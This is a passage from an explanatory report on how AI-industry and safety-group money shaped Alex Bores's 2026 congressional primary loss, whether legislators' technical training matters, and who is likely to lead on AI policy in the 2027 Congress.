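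The survey is only indirect evidence for that, because it recorded officials' level of education but not their field of study. Local officials also rarely write AI law. Most of those surveyed thought they were unlikely to make decisions about AI soon, and just over half felt too poorly informed to make them.

### The primary that Bores lost

In 2026 Bores ran for an open U.S. House seat in Manhattan. His main opponent in the Democratic primary was Micah Lasher, another state assemblyman. *How a New York Primary Wound Up at the Center* (Nichols, 2026) describes Lasher as a former aide to Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman, and to Michael Bloomberg when he was mayor.

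Leading the Future, a political group that wants lighter regulation of AI, made Bores its main target. Its donors include Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $12.5 million each, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). A co-founder of Palantir, Bores's former employer, also donated. Bores told the Associated Press that he had left Palantir because of its work on immigration enforcement (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*, 2026).

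Groups that want stronger regulation then defended him. The largest, Public First, received $20 million from Anthropic. Its head, the former congressman Brad Carson, told Brown and colleagues that it had already raised $30 million from non-profits, so Anthropic's contribution would be 40% of the combined $50 million.

By 17 June these groups had spent more than $10 million on Bores. AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores* cites federal election data showing final totals of $19.26 million for him and $8.15 million against him. Lasher won the vote on 23 June by 39.1% to 35%. The Information puts the margin at about 5,000 votes, which implies that about 122,000 people voted. On that estimate, Bores's outside supporters spent roughly $450 for every vote he received.

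It isn't clear whether the money defeated Bores or helped him. Lasher was the favourite, and Bloomberg gave $10 million to support him. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that supports AI regulation, said Bores had been polling in single digits until Leading the Future attacked him, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Calvin wants other candidates to believe that such attacks backfire, but Leading the Future didn't celebrate the result.

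Bores and Lasher allow an unusually close comparison because they belonged to the same party, served in the same chamber and sought the same seat, but only Bores had a technical background. Lasher co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and Carson said before the vote, "We win either way." After his victory, Lasher pledged to pursue the same agenda on AI.

If Bores and Lasher would vote the same way, Bores's training could matter only in the work before a vote. Bores wrote the RAISE Act and Lasher signed it, but a roll-call vote would never show that difference.

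### Capture by which company?

Bores's rivals called him a pawn in a fight between two companies. That charge is weak for the RAISE Act, because the New York legislature passed it in June 2025, before Leading the Future existed and about a year before the groups that Anthropic supports spent millions on him. Those groups chose him because of a position he already held. Bores also showed little loyalty to his old employer, whose co-founder helped pay for the attacks on him.

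The charge would have been stronger if he had won, because he would have owed part of his victory to $19 million from such groups and would soon have voted on rules that affect Anthropic and its competitors. Even if he had voted sincerely every time, nobody could have been sure of it. A captured member and an independent one would vote the same way if strict safety rules helped both the public and Anthropic.

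Some of the clearest examples of industry drafting in 2026 did not require a legislator. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, circulated language that became a White House agreement on AI in September, according to reporting summarised in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). The agreement relies on voluntary commitments by companies.

### Who will want to run next

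Campaign money can also change who becomes a legislator. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that the spending was partly a signal to other politicians. Leading the Future was warning them that anyone who leads a push for regulation without the industry's input will become a target, while Public First was assuring them that such a person will have support.

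Leading the Future targeted Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, but not the co-sponsor who was beating him. According to the spending tracker Citation Needed, its network spent $16.5 million supporting candidates of both parties, nothing opposing Republicans, and about $8 million opposing Democrats, which is roughly what it spent on Bores alone. A legislator who watched this race might conclude that it is safe to vote for AI rules but not to write them. If technical training matters most in raising subjects and drafting bills, that conclusion would discourage the work in which trained members are most useful.

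Bores's technical career was also a political burden. His opponents could attack him for having worked at Palantir, and his knowledge of AI drew the attention of AI companies. Lasher, by contrast, could tell both sides, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you." But the attention nearly got Bores, a little-known assemblyman, elected to Congress, so his example might encourage an ambitious engineer.

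One race can't show which effect is stronger, and the groups' overall records don't help much because both mostly support sitting members, who nearly always win anyway. By the summer, 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won their primaries, one had lost and two were still waiting. Public First had won 10 of 11 races, all but Bores's, according to an article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) concluded in July that no candidate had clearly won or lost because of AI alone.

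Like Bores, the Utah state legislator Doug Fiefia has worked in the industry but isn't its ally. Fiefia, a Republican and former Google employee, resisted White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill. He campaigned against the industry's money and won his race in June. He told Axios that he would continue the same work in the state Senate.

### Who will lead in 2027

Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress on 3 January 2027. Committee chairs aren't yet final, but the people most likely to lead on AI are already visible:

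| Member | Role | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Hakeem Jeffries (D) | Speaker-designate of the House | Law |
| Chuck Schumer (D) | Expected Senate majority leader | Law |
| Zoe Lofgren (D) | Seeking to chair the House Science Committee | Law |
| Lori Trahan (D) | Planning bills on testing and liability | Congressional aide, then software company executive |
| George Whitesides (D) | Co-chair of a new AI safety caucus | Master's in remote sensing; ran the spaceflight company Virgin Galactic |
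| Don Beyer (D) | Co-chair of the caucus | Car dealer; has studied machine learning |
| Nathaniel Moran (R) | Co-chair of the caucus | Law |

The three legislators who have, or may gain, the most formal power are lawyers. Trahan's main bill would have independent experts test leading models against safety standards, and another would clarify when companies are liable for harm, her office told Reuters (*Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress*, Claims Journal, 2026). She has worked in the software industry but has no technical degree, so whether she counts as technically trained depends on the definition.

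Technical knowledge is most concentrated in the caucus that *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (Whitesides, 2026) announced in November. A caucus can brief members and recruit co-sponsors, but it can't pass a bill or compel anyone to testify. The founders plan to bring in developers, independent experts and officials after AI security incidents. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) reports that seven of the 26 founding members are Republicans. This party mix matters more than the members' degrees if legislators follow colleagues they already trust, including some from the other party.

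Democrats don't agree on how to regulate AI. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who caucuses with them, wants to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, while Lofgren speaks of "responsible regulations" that also foster innovation. President Trump has repeatedly rejected mandatory rules. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both chambers, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Democrats could instead attach AI provisions to bills that Congress has to pass each year.

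Congress can investigate without the president's signature. Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, wants AI executives to testify under oath, and Jeffries has promised an inquiry into the chipmaker Nvidia and the Commerce Department, according to *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026). Technical training could be especially useful in such hearings, because a member who recognizes an evasive answer can follow up at once without having to wait for a note from staff.

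Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat and former CIA analyst, wants a joint congressional committee on AI safety. Her model is the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Congress set up in 1946 to oversee nuclear technology. Its members served for years, had their own specialist staff and wrote most nuclear legislation. One of its chairmen, Chet Holifield, who had previously sold men's clothing, became one of the best-informed people in Congress on nuclear power.
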